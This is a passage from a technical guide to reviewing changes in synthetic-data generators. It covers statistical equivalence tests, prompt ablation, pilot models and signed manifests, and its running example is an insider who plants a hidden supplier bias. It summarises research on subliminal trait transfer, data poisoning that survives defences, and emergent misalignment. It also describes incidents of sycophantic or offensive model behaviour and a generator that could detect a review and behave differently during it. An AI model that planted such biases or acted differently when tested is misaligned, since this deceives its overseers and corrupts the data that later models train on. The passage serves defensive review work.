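(*d* + δ) / SE > 1.645  and  (*d* − δ) / SE < −1.645

Passing both tests rules out a fall of δ or more (the left-hand test) and a rise of δ or more (the right-hand test). Suppose the reviewer uses 2,500 supplier requests, and Northvale's recommendations go from 500 to 520. The difference is 0.8 points, with a standard error of 1.14. With a margin of 3 points, the two test statistics are 3.33 and −1.93, so the versions pass. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval, from −1.1 to +2.7 points, lies entirely inside the margin. The sample of 100 requests fails because its interval runs from −4 to +16 points.

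This test needs about 3,050 supplier answers from each version to give a harmless edit an 80% chance of passing. It needs only about 760 from each if the requests vary as much as in the packaging example and the reviewer pairs them. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers.

The margin should be the smallest change that would matter, which Lakens calls the smallest effect size of interest. A margin of three points on 5,000 supplier requests amounts to 150 records in a million. A much narrower margin would reject harmless edits, since ordinary requests for brevity can move Northvale's share by a point or two. A wider one would let an insider hide a larger change. With 3,050 answers per version, a true rise of 2 points would pass about a quarter of the time, and a rise of 1 point about 60% of the time.

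Testing many equivalence claims creates the opposite problem to testing many slices. An edit has to pass every test, so one that breaks a claim still has at most a 5% chance of approval, but a harmless edit becomes more likely to be rejected as claims are added. With 20 independent claims and an 80% chance of passing each, a harmless edit would pass them all only about 1% of the time. Raising the chance of passing all 20 to 90% takes about 7,000 answers per version for each claim like the one about suppliers. The declaration should therefore cover only the few properties that matter most. Slices and probes can search for other changes, but finding none doesn't establish equivalence.

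### Two accidental side changes at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. The update combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

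One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, which altered the judge that the model learned from. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. This account is OpenAI's own early assessment and concerns a finished model, not a data generator. But it shows how an update can do well on every improvement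 its developers measure while getting worse at something they never declared would stay the same.

A later case shows why reviewers also need to test inputs that an edit is not supposed to affect. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times as many per response as other responses.

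To find out why mentions of creatures such as goblins had increased, OpenAI compared outputs from the same training tasks that did and did not contain those words. The Nerdy reward was higher for outputs with the words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Developers then reused some of the model's outputs as training data, and a search of the data for GPT-5.5 turned up many more mentions of goblins.

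This is probably the closest published case to a faulty generator edit. A judge gave slightly higher scores to outputs containing a harmless-looking word, "goblin", and the bias spread through synthetic data to a later model. Although goblins are easy to notice, OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause.

### Splitting the edit

Once a reviewer has found a side change, the simplest way to locate its cause is to test each part of the edit separately. The brevity edit adds two sentences, which makes four prompts to compare. The reviewer might see either of these patterns in Northvale's share:

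| Added to the old prompt | One sentence responsible | Combination responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% |
| "Keep answers under 80 words." | 21% | 20% |
| "When the user has to choose, name one option and give one reason." | 29% | 21% |
| Both sentences | 30% | 30% |

In the middle column, the author can drop the sentence about choosing and keep most of the reduction in length. In the right-hand column, each sentence is almost harmless alone, so a reviewer who approved them separately without testing them together would miss the shift. The joint effect is 30 − 20 − 21 + 20, or 9 points. Detecting it takes about 670 supplier answers from each of the four prompts, because the estimate includes the errors of all four percentages.

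Keeping or removing each of ten sentences gives 1,024 combinations, so engineers usually remove one line at a time from the full prompt, a method called ablation. xAI did this in July 2025, after an update mistakenly brought back old instructions for Grok and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company blamed three instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people "who are politically correct" and one telling it to match the tone of the post.

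Anthropic used ablation on an edit much like the brevity example. In April 2026 it told its coding assistant, Claude Code, to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final answer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. After users complained about quality, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it. It now runs a broad set of tests for each model on every change to that prompt and still tests prompts line by line.

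Removing one line at a time can miss the cause of a change when two lines have the same effect. If either line is enough to push Northvale to 30%, removing just one changes nothing, so neither appears to be responsible. Adding each line alone to the old prompt would show that both have the effect.

### Comparing the edit with a plainer one

Splitting shows which sentence causes the shift, but not whether any request for brevity would have the same effect. To find that out, the reviewer can give the declared purpose to another engineer, who hasn't seen the submitted edit, and ask for a plain version. Suppose that engineer writes "Answer in 80 words or fewer", and the reviewer gets these results on supplier requests:

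| Version | Average length | Northvale's share |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 140 words | 20% |
| Plain edit | 73 words | 22% |
| Submitted edit | 72 words | 30% |

Shortening the answers seems to account for about 2 points of the rise, and the submitted wording for the other 8. Detecting the difference between the two edits takes about 470 supplier answers from each. The developer can adopt the plain edit, so the reviewer doesn't have to decide whether the author meant to favour Northvale.

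The comparison also makes a general search for differences more useful. Both edits produce answers of about 70 words, so a classifier can't use length to distinguish their outputs and has to rely on other differences.

One plain edit can still mislead, because it might also happen to favour Northvale, or lower its share by chance. For an important edit, the reviewer should ask several people to write plain versions independently. If the second engineer and the insider both ask the same AI model to write the instruction, they may get nearly the same sentence. If every plain edit raises Northvale's share to 30%, the author is probably innocent, but the developer still has to decide whether shorter answers are worth 500 extra recommendations.

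### Matching answers on length

When the outputs already exist, the reviewer can limit the comparison to answers of similar length. Suppose the old version kept its answers under 80 words on 500 of the 5,000 supplier requests and recommended Northvale in 100 of those answers. If the new version also answers those 500 requests in under 80 words but recommends Northvale in 150 of them, length does not explain the difference.

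But matching can also hide a real shift. Suppose the old version's 500 short answers already named Northvale 30% of the time, perhaps because short answers tend to name only the best-known firm. The matched comparison then shows no difference, even though the edit makes all 5,000 answers short and the finished dataset contains 500 more recommendations of Northvale. The matched result explains how the shift came about, but it isn't a reason to approve the edit, because the model will train on the whole dataset.

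Matching on length alone can also create a false alarm. In the packaging example, the old version recommends Northvale in 80% of its answers to packaging requests and in no others. Suppose none of its answers to packaging requests were short, though some of its other answers were, and a harmless edit now shortens every answer. Northvale's share of short answers rises from 0% to 20%, although its share for each kind of request is unchanged. Comparing answers of similar length to the same request avoids this error, but leaves fewer answers to compare, and none if the old version never gave that request a short answer.

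Matching is therefore the weakest of the three methods. It takes almost no effort, so it is a reasonable first check, but the reviewer should rely on the other two where possible.

### Describing undeclared changes in words

All three methods work best when the reviewer already suspects Northvale. A language model can look for changes that nobody has named by reading outputs from both versions and describing how they differ. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), Zhong, Snell and colleagues had GPT-3 read five texts from each of two collections and propose descriptions of the difference. Another model then ranked the proposals by checking them on 400 random pairs of texts. For 41 of 54 pairs of collections, the best system's top five descriptions included one that matched or nearly matched a human description. In a follow-up, *Goal Driven Discovery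 of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023), a model also rewrote each proposal so that a checker could apply it to one text at a time.

Pope and colleagues adapted this approach to look for side effects of changes to a language model. Their method has five steps:

1. Sort the prompts into groups by subject, and have both versions answer the same prompts.
2. Divide each group's prompts into a set for finding differences and a set for checking them.
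3. Show a strong model about 20 answers from each version to the first set, and have it describe how their content differs.
4. Give a cheaper model that description and an answer from the second set, without revealing which version wrote it. The model scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the first version.
5. Test whether the scores separate the versions, and use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to hold the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

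The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a random answer from the first version gets a higher score than a random answer from the second. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The test with 36 personas compared Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model told to answer as a particular persona, such as a believer in Hinduism, with four runs per persona. On average, 34.6 of the 35 groups of prompts about other personas produced a description that passed the statistical test, with a mean AUC of 0.94. The finding that 65% of these groups identified the persona depends on a language model's judgement of which descriptions matched. On 60 descriptions, that model agreed with two human raters 83% and 77% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

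Pope and colleagues used strong personas set by prompt, so the results don't show that the method can detect faint shifts. The prompt also told the model to speak as if the opinions were its own, an instruction the unmodified model never received. That alone probably made the two easier to tell apart. In the paper's worked example, the first point in the description is that the unmodified model speaks as a neutral AI. The method was much worse at identifying personas the model was reluctant to play. Only 10% of groups identified the persona opposed to LGBTQ rights, compared with 88% for one who wanted to influence the world.

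Pope and colleagues then applied the method to three real changes. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed the test, over three runs:

| Change | Statements about personality and values (135 groups) | Unfinished sentences from Wikipedia (50 groups) | Questions about misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37 | 13 |
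| Unlearning | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

In reasoning distillation, a developer trains one model on the written reasoning of another. In this case, a Llama model was trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 and, as expected, reasoned step by step. It also rejected harm more consistently and expressed more support for human oversight. A reviewer might welcome these changes but would still want them declared.

Knowledge editing changes individual facts directly in a model's weights. Pope and colleagues altered ten facts, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, described entertainers as exiles or political prisoners, and was more willing to justify deception. On a standard test of yes-or-no questions about personality and values, its answers moved by only about 1.5 points on average. Of the three changes, this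 one is the most relevant to generator edits, because the intended change was narrow and the side changes barely affected the usual scores.

The unlearning experiment compared a Llama model with a copy that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The copy more often left sentences unfinished or gave vague and incorrect answers on unrelated subjects, but the effect was small, with AUCs no higher than 0.644. No description passed for the statements about personality and values, which Pope and colleagues take as evidence that the method doesn't invent differences. Comparing a model version with itself would be a more direct check, because unlearning may have affected those statements too.

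Even a description that named Northvale would probably fail the test. Scoring the answers perfectly by the description "the new version recommends Northvale more often" would give an AUC of only 0.55 on supplier requests. Pope and colleagues used between 80 and 400 scored answers per description. At their strictest threshold, their formula requires an AUC of about 0.72 with 80 answers and 0.60 with 400.

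The number of descriptions that pass also depends on the scoring model. For knowledge editing, an average of 29 descriptions per set of prompts passed with Qwen3 as the scorer, compared with 14 with a Gemini model and 17 with GPT-5-nano. A description that passes can contain false details, because it often combines several claimed differences and can pass when only some of them distinguish the versions. The reviewer should split it into single claims and test each on new outputs.

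The method costs about 9 cents per description, so it is still worth running on most edits. The reviewer can compare the submitted edit with the plain one to get fewer descriptions about length. Pope and colleagues also give the describing model a list of themes that earlier descriptions have covered and ask it for different ones. A reviewer could include the declared change in that list from the start.

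### Approving, testing further or rejecting

The developer should fix the decision rule before anyone sees results. It might look like this:

| Decision | Results |
|---|---|
| Approve | The improvement reaches its declared size, every equivalence interval lies inside its margin, and no undeclared difference persists on fresh inputs |
| Test further | An interval crosses its margin, nobody has retested a newly found difference, or a reader has a specific doubt that no test covers |
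| Reject | The improvement falls short, an interval lies wholly outside its margin, or an undeclared difference persists |

With 2,500 supplier requests, the submitted brevity edit would show a rise of about 10 points, with a 90% interval from 8 to 12. The whole interval is outside the 3-point margin, so the reviewer would reject the edit even though its answers are as short as promised.

Further testing should happen only once, on new inputs and with a sample size fixed in advance. If an interval still crosses its margin, the edit fails. Because the edit has two chances to pass, each test should use a 95% interval instead of a 90% one, which keeps the chance of wrongly accepting a broken claim at 5% or less. The earlier close result of 500 and 520 recommendations would no longer pass at the first attempt, because its 95% interval reaches 3.03 points.

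The rule should include a reader's doubts because of what happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when metrics look good. Where possible, the generator's reviewer should turn a doubt into a measurement. For example, if a reader finds the new answers too flattering, the reviewer can have a judge rate flattery in both versions on fresh inputs.

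The edit's author has to explain any undeclared difference, and the reviewer has to test the explanation. Suppose the author says that Northvale gained only because short answers name the best-known firm. If so, a plain request for brevity should raise Northvale's share by about as much, and in markets where another firm is better known, that firm should gain instead. The plain edit above raised Northvale's share by 2 points, not 10, so the explanation fails. When a release combines several edits, as the GPT-4o update did, each author can truthfully say that their own part passed. The person who combines the edits should therefore file a declaration for the whole release and answer for its side changes.

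A side change isn't acceptable just because its explanation is correct. The author can add the change to the declaration and resubmit, and the person responsible for the dataset then decides whether they want it. That person shouldn't report to the author, or an insider with enough authority could approve their own exception.

Differences inside the margin can add up over successive edits, so the reviewer should also test each new version against an older approved one, using the same 3-point margin for the total change.

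## Training small models on the old and new data

Two datasets can pass every text comparison and still produce models that behave differently. A reviewer can check for this by training pilot models, which are small or briefly trained models, on data from each version of the generator and comparing their behavior. This takes more compute than comparing text, but it measures how the data affects a model.

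### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The clearest reason to train pilot models is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. In their main experiment, a system prompt gives a teacher model a preference, such as a love of owls, and the teacher then continues lists of numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything but numbers in the right format. The experimenters then train a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists without the system prompt. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

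A preference for a brand, which is similar to a preference for a supplier like Northvale, can spread in the same way. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes giving a Llama model a hidden preference for the soft drink Fanta by training it on the teacher's probabilities for each token of unrelated text.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether more complex traits can spread too:

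| What the teacher did | What the student trained on | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted letters accurately | 11,000 answers to unrelated instructions | 44.1% of counts correct | 26.6% after training on an ordinary teacher's answers |
| Answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name | About 90,000 number lists | French in 23.5% of such answers | 0% if the prompt contained a man's name |
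| Cheated at chess | 100,000 number lists | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The letter-counting student learned from the text alone. The French and chess students also received the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. Most generators don't store these probabilities. A student trained on text alone first answered in French only after about 3.4 million number lists, and it did so at most 17% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer can happen, but don't claim to know how much it matters in real training.

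### Why the starting model matters

The owl preference passes between copies of the same base model, but Cloud and colleagues found that it did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues saw the same pattern with letter counting. A Nemotron model trained on the Qwen teacher's answers got 9.5% of counts right, compared with 9.3% for one trained on an ordinary Qwen model's answers. Training Nemotron directly on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%, so it could learn the task.

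Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and the teacher's then change by a small amount *a*. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about *Ja*, where *J* is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the parameters. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

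*s* = η*J*ᵀ*Ja*

and the overlap between the two changes is

*a* · *s* = η‖*Ja*‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. This holds for any input, including a list of numbers. If the teacher took a small training step on some task, the student's step will, to a first approximation, improve the student's performance on that task or leave it unchanged. If the models start with different parameters, their outputs differ for many other reasons and the argument fails.

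The theorem covers only one step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that a whole training run stays aligned with the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer runs with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that its training ignored. The student began with the same parameters and learned only to match the spare outputs, on images of random noise. It still recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

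In those runs, the student's updates were almost perpendicular to the direction that would have improved digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). But the similarity was positive on 78% of steps, and the small effects added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each update that pointed in the improving direction, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before.

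### Narrow data with broad effects

Records with an obvious but narrow fault can also change a model's behaviour far outside their subject. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw and no explanation. The model then wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new tasks. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of selected questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. With GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful answers was about 50%.

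In one of their control experiments, they trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching purposes. Those models did not become broadly misaligned. Suppose an edit to a code generator trims requests to one sentence and so deletes the user's explanation that the code is for a security class. Comparing the old and new answers would show no difference, but training on the new records could make a model harm people who ask for ordinary help.

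A few bad records are unlikely to have this effect. Betley and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and further training on a smaller number of harmless examples greatly reduced it. The risk is therefore greatest when one generator supplies most of the data for a training stage, especially the last stage.

### Training matched pilots

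The pilots should differ only in which version of the generator wrote their data:

1. Fix the starting model, the training method, the number of records and the evaluations.
2. Have both versions write a dataset from the same inputs.
3. Train one pilot on each dataset, using the same random seed for the order of the records and any random starting parameters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new seeds.
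5. Run the same evaluations and held-out probes on every pilot.
6. Compare the average scores, counting each trained model as one observation.

Each repeat needs freshly generated data, because the random seed used to generate the data can matter more than the training seed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the generation seed mattered much more for subliminal learning. If a reviewer trained 16 pilots on a single dataset from each version, a difference between versions could be due to chance in which records were generated, and more training seeds would not reveal that.

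The evaluations should include direct questions about a suspected preference and everyday requests. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but still mentioned the teacher's favourite in answers to everyday questions. Models can also state a preference when asked before they start mentioning it elsewhere, and *Distill to Detect* selects models at that stage of training.

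The system prompt used in evaluation also affects the results. In one of Nief and colleagues' settings, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when evaluated with the system prompt from training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Betley and colleagues likewise got more misaligned answers when they asked for a format close to that of the training data. A reviewer should therefore test each pilot with the system prompt and format used in training and with those expected in real use.

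If the pilot models differ, Pope and colleagues' method for describing side effects in words can be used on them directly, since it was designed to compare two models.

### How many runs the noise requires

Two pilots trained on data from the same version will not score exactly the same. If *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *d* is the true difference between the versions, the number of runs needed from each version is:

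*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / *d*²

This is the two-proportion formula from earlier, with the variance between runs in place of the variance between outputs. It gives 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 16 runs per version, or 32 trained models. Detecting a half-point difference takes about 63 runs per version.

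Real noise can be larger. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models several times on the same data and found standard deviations as high as 2 points on most benchmarks for some datasets. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 1-point difference would take about 63 runs per version. Acquired traits can vary even more. Kitkana and Arora's digit recognisers ranged from 26% to 76% accuracy over 100 seeds, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points, and the three French-speaking students ranged from 15% to 38.8%.

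With only three pilots per version, a two-sided permutation test cannot reach the 5% threshold. There are 20 ways to divide the six models into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value is 10%, even if every new pilot scores higher than every old one. With four pilots per version, there are 70 ways to divide the models, and the smallest possible p-value is 2.9%.

Asking each pilot more questions reduces the noise from chance in its answers, but not the differences between training runs. If a pilot recommends Northvale 20% of the time, its measured rate will vary by chance by about 1.3 points on 1,000 supplier requests and 0.4 points on 10,000.

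Pilots are therefore better at detecting a large change in a specific behaviour than a small change in a benchmark score. Suppose pilots trained on the old data recommend Northvale 20% of the time and those trained on the new data do so 30% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs. Four runs per version would detect the difference about 90% of the time.

This assumes the pilots have enough relevant data to learn from. A pilot trained on 20,000 random records from the batch would get only about 100 supplier requests, and the new version of those records would contain only about 10 more recommendations of Northvale than the old. The reviewer can instead combine all 5,000 supplier records with 15,000 others. That pilot is much more likely to learn the shift, but supplier requests make up a quarter of its data instead of 0.5%, so the result doesn't predict how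 strongly the final model will favour Northvale.

### What a smaller or different pilot can miss

*DataDecide* is the most direct evidence on whether small runs predict large ones. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 pretraining datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large one. This was true for about 80% of pairs when the small models had 150 million parameters, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Models of that size take roughly 2% of the computing power of the largest. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better with the same amount of computing power.

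Predictions improved with a finer measure, the probability that a tiny model gave to the correct answer. On several benchmarks, this measure predicted the winner more than 80% of the time, using 0.01% of the computing power. A reviewer can similarly measure the probability that a pilot model gives to "Northvale" as the next word after "The supplier I recommend is". Feng and colleagues used this kind of measure for animals and found that it changed before the sampled answers did.

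But *DataDecide* measured only capability, such as answering science questions, and its datasets differed far more than the outputs of two versions of a generator usually would. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of behaviour, and the scattered evidence is mixed. Lamerton and Roger trained their secret loyalty into models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and it appeared in about 70% of matching conversations at every size. A small pilot would have predicted that well, provided the reviewer had the right probe. But emergent misalignment was nearly absent in the weaker models that Betley and colleagues tested, so a small pilot could have missed it. One possible explanation is that small models can copy behaviour that appears directly in the data but are less likely to generalise from it.

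A pilot with a different base model can miss subliminal learning, for the reason the letter-counting experiment showed. If the generator's writing model and the production model share a base, the pilot should share it too. However, Feng and colleagues did find weak transfer between different base models.

The training method can matter just as much. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small addition to a model instead of all its parameters. The rank sets how many parameters that addition has. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and concluded that it was a side effect of LoRA. Feng and colleagues dispute this. With 25,800 number lists, a student trained in full named the cat 3% of the time, and one trained with the lowest rank of LoRA named it 87% of the time. With 500,000 lists, however,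 full training also transferred the preference strongly. (They chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer for each method, so a typical run might show less.)

A LoRA pilot can therefore overstate the effect on a fully trained production model, and a full-training pilot can miss the effect if it uses too little data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples. Repeating a small dataset is a poor substitute for more distinct examples. After 40 passes over 10,000 lists, Feng and colleagues' higher-rank students showed less of the preference than students that had made two passes over 25,800 different lists.

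The safest pilot is a short version of the production training run, with the same starting point and training method and as much of the new data as the budget allows. Smaller pilots are useful for rejecting bad edits early, but a clean result from one is weak grounds for approval.

### Cheaper signals from inside the model

Some methods detect a trait from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A tester can find a direction for a trait by averaging the activations when the model shows the trait and subtracting their average when it doesn't. Chen, Arditi and colleagues call such directions persona vectors in a 2025 paper of that name. Betley and colleagues cite that paper as showing that adding or subtracting these vectors changes how much emergent misalignment a model displays.

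To use a direction *v* for screening data, the reviewer gives the production model's starting point each input with the old version's answer and then with the new version's. If *h*(old) and *h*(new) are the resulting activations, the predicted shift is:

average of (*h*(new) − *h*(old)) · *v* / ‖*v*‖

A positive result suggests that training on the new data will push the model towards the trait. The test takes only one pass through the data and no training. But it works only for traits the reviewer thought to test, and it can miss a trait that doesn't show in the text. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found no correlation between the model's activations on number lists and the direction for the animal hidden in them.

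They had more success with gradients, which show how training on a record would change the model. The average gradient correlated with the hidden animal, but they report this only for steered teachers, whose preference came from a vector added to their activations. An insider who edits a prompt would not leave that kind of trace.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues tried to predict which preferences would pass to a student (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026). For each of 16 animals, they measured how the teacher's system prompt shifted a model's activations, then added that shift to the unprompted model. In a Qwen model, how often the model then named the animal correlated at 0.75 with how often a trained student named it. Preferences for the four animals that the model never named after the shift was added didn't transfer at all. Peacocks were an exception. Adding the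 shift worked well, but the student needed ten passes through the data instead of two to learn the preference.

After training the pilot models, the reviewer can compare their activations as well as their answers. Blank and colleagues found that training shifted a student's activations in much the same direction as the system prompt had shifted the teacher's. For students trained on clean data, the cosine similarity between the two shifts stayed at about 0.1. Cancelling the student's shift along its own learned direction removed more than half of the trait.

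Hadley and Gultepe, by contrast, found that students of steered teachers moved in the teacher's direction but students of prompted teachers did not, even though they had picked up the preference at least as strongly. They also listed the words that each student's internal shift made more likely. The lists included the right animal for four students of steered teachers, but not for four students of prompted teachers. One student of a prompted teacher preferred cats, but its list included "adorable" and "foxes".

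The two studies used different models and defined the teacher's direction differently. Blank and colleagues measured the effect of the system prompt, while Hadley and Gultepe used the activations produced by asking the model about the animal. For a prompt edit, the reviewer should probably copy Blank and colleagues. This means running the generator's writing model with the old and new prompts on the same inputs, then checking whether the pilots' activations differ in the same direction as the writing model's. The pilots have to start from that writing model, or their activations won't be comparable. Here too, comparing the submitted edit with a plainer one would remove most of the effect of the declared change. Nobody appears to have tested this on a real generator.

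### Whether reading the data is enough

Pilots would be unnecessary if reviewers could find every harmful change by checking the data, but researchers disagree about how many they can find. Lamerton and Roger are fairly optimistic, because their monitor found poisoned conversations even in their most diluted dataset. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report that some poisoning survived every data-level defence they tested, and they recommend also checking the model's internals and auditing it after training. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also concludes that checking the training data may not be enough and that developers should evaluate the trained model.

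The disagreement comes partly from the kind of data each team studied. Lamerton and Roger planted conversations that openly encouraged violence, whereas a reader would find nothing so noticeable in a list of numbers.

Later work has qualified the more pessimistic findings. Feng and colleagues describe investigations which found that the data from *Phantom Transfer* keeps subtle traces of the hidden preference, and that people and language models can often identify the preference by reading the data. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) looked for these traces automatically. They computed embeddings of the suspect answers, subtracted the embeddings of clean reference answers, and compared the result with a list of possible topics. This identified the hidden topic with a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.83 when they knew which model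 had written the data and 0.46 when they didn't (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing).

This method suits the review of a generator edit because the reviewer knows which model wrote the data and can use the old version's answers to the same inputs as the clean reference. An ordinary monitor that receives one finished dataset has neither advantage. However, the declared change will also affect the embeddings, and a correlation of 0.83 still leaves some errors.

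For most edits, comparing the text is probably enough, and pilots can be reserved for cases where the text is least informative. Pilots are most justified when an edit replaces or retrains the writing model and that model shares a base with the production model, because a hidden trait in the new writer could pass through data that looks clean. They are also worthwhile when an edit changes most of the data for a training stage. For smaller edits, the developer could train one set of pilots every few months on data from the current generator and from an older approved version, which would test the combined effect of the edits made between them.

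## Making sure the tested generator is the one that runs

The tests so far cover only the generator that the reviewer ran, which may not be the one that writes the training data. Suppose the developer rejects the submitted brevity edit and approves the plainer one, "Answer in 80 words or fewer". If the production job reads its prompt from a folder that the insider can write to, the insider can restore the rejected sentences after approval. Northvale's share of supplier recommendations then rises to 30%, while the test results on file still show 22%.

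Forethought's note on data poisoning raises the same problem for finished models. It suggests that frontier AI companies may not yet reliably stop people from swapping a widely used model for another one. This is only a suspicion, but the reasoning is sound, since a better audit doesn't help if the audited model isn't the one in use.

### How the two versions come apart

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
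| An edit after approval | Somebody restores the rejected sentences in the prompt file |
| An unpinned dependency | The job installs the newest release of a text-cleaning library, which drops different records |
| A hosted model | The provider updates the model but keeps its name |
| Different seed data | The production run includes queries from a trade forum that the reviewer never saw |
| A runtime flag | The person who starts the job lowers the judge's pass mark from 4 to 3 |
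| Test detection | The generator recognises a review and behaves differently during it |

Ordinary software has the same weaknesses. *Threats & mitigations*, part of the SLSA guidelines for protecting software production, describes an attacker who builds a program from the official code but sets a compiler flag that inserts malicious behaviour. It also describes an attacker who plants a false entry in a cache, a store of earlier results that later jobs reuse. A pipeline like *FineInstructions* could cache its 18 million templates, and an insider who altered the cached templates would change the answers without touching the code or any prompt.

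The best-known case of test detection is Volkswagen's. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that software in the company's diesel cars detected official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, and ran the full pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the gap by measuring exhaust from moving cars. Volkswagen later agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle the allegations, according to a Justice Department notice cited by Banerjee and Aarne.

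A generator's code could detect a test by checking for a job name that contains "review", or for a batch of 5,000 inputs instead of a million. A careful reader might find such a check in code, but a writing model could learn the same behavior in training, and nobody can read that in its weights. The reviewer should therefore start test jobs the same way as production jobs, with similar names and batch sizes. Measuring the generator's output in ordinary use is more reliable, and that kind of measurement exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

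### A manifest for the approved edit

A manifest is a signed list of the exact components of a generator, each identified by a cryptographic hash. For the plain brevity edit it might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Component | What the entry covers | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The saved version, or commit, of the pipeline's code and the exact version of every library | 4e1b… |
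| Prompt | The whole writing prompt, including "Answer in 80 words or fewer" | a07c… |
| Rubric | The judge's written criteria | 61d9… |
| Model weights | The writing model and the judge | c2f8…, 09be… |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, length limit and the rule for choosing random seeds | 7a35… |
| Filters | The filter code and the pass marks | e814… |
| Input set | The million seed inputs, in order | 5dc0… |

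Restoring the rejected sentences would change the second hash, so the manifest would no longer match. The check works only if nobody can build two files with the same hash. With SHA-1, an old hash function, an attacker can build two such files. They can then get the harmless one approved and use the other. SLSA therefore recommends a stronger function such as SHA-256.

Settings people type when they start a job are harder to check than settings in a file. The SLSA format for build records advises developers to move such settings into versioned files where possible. In this manifest, the pass mark is part of the filter entry, so nobody can set it from the command line.

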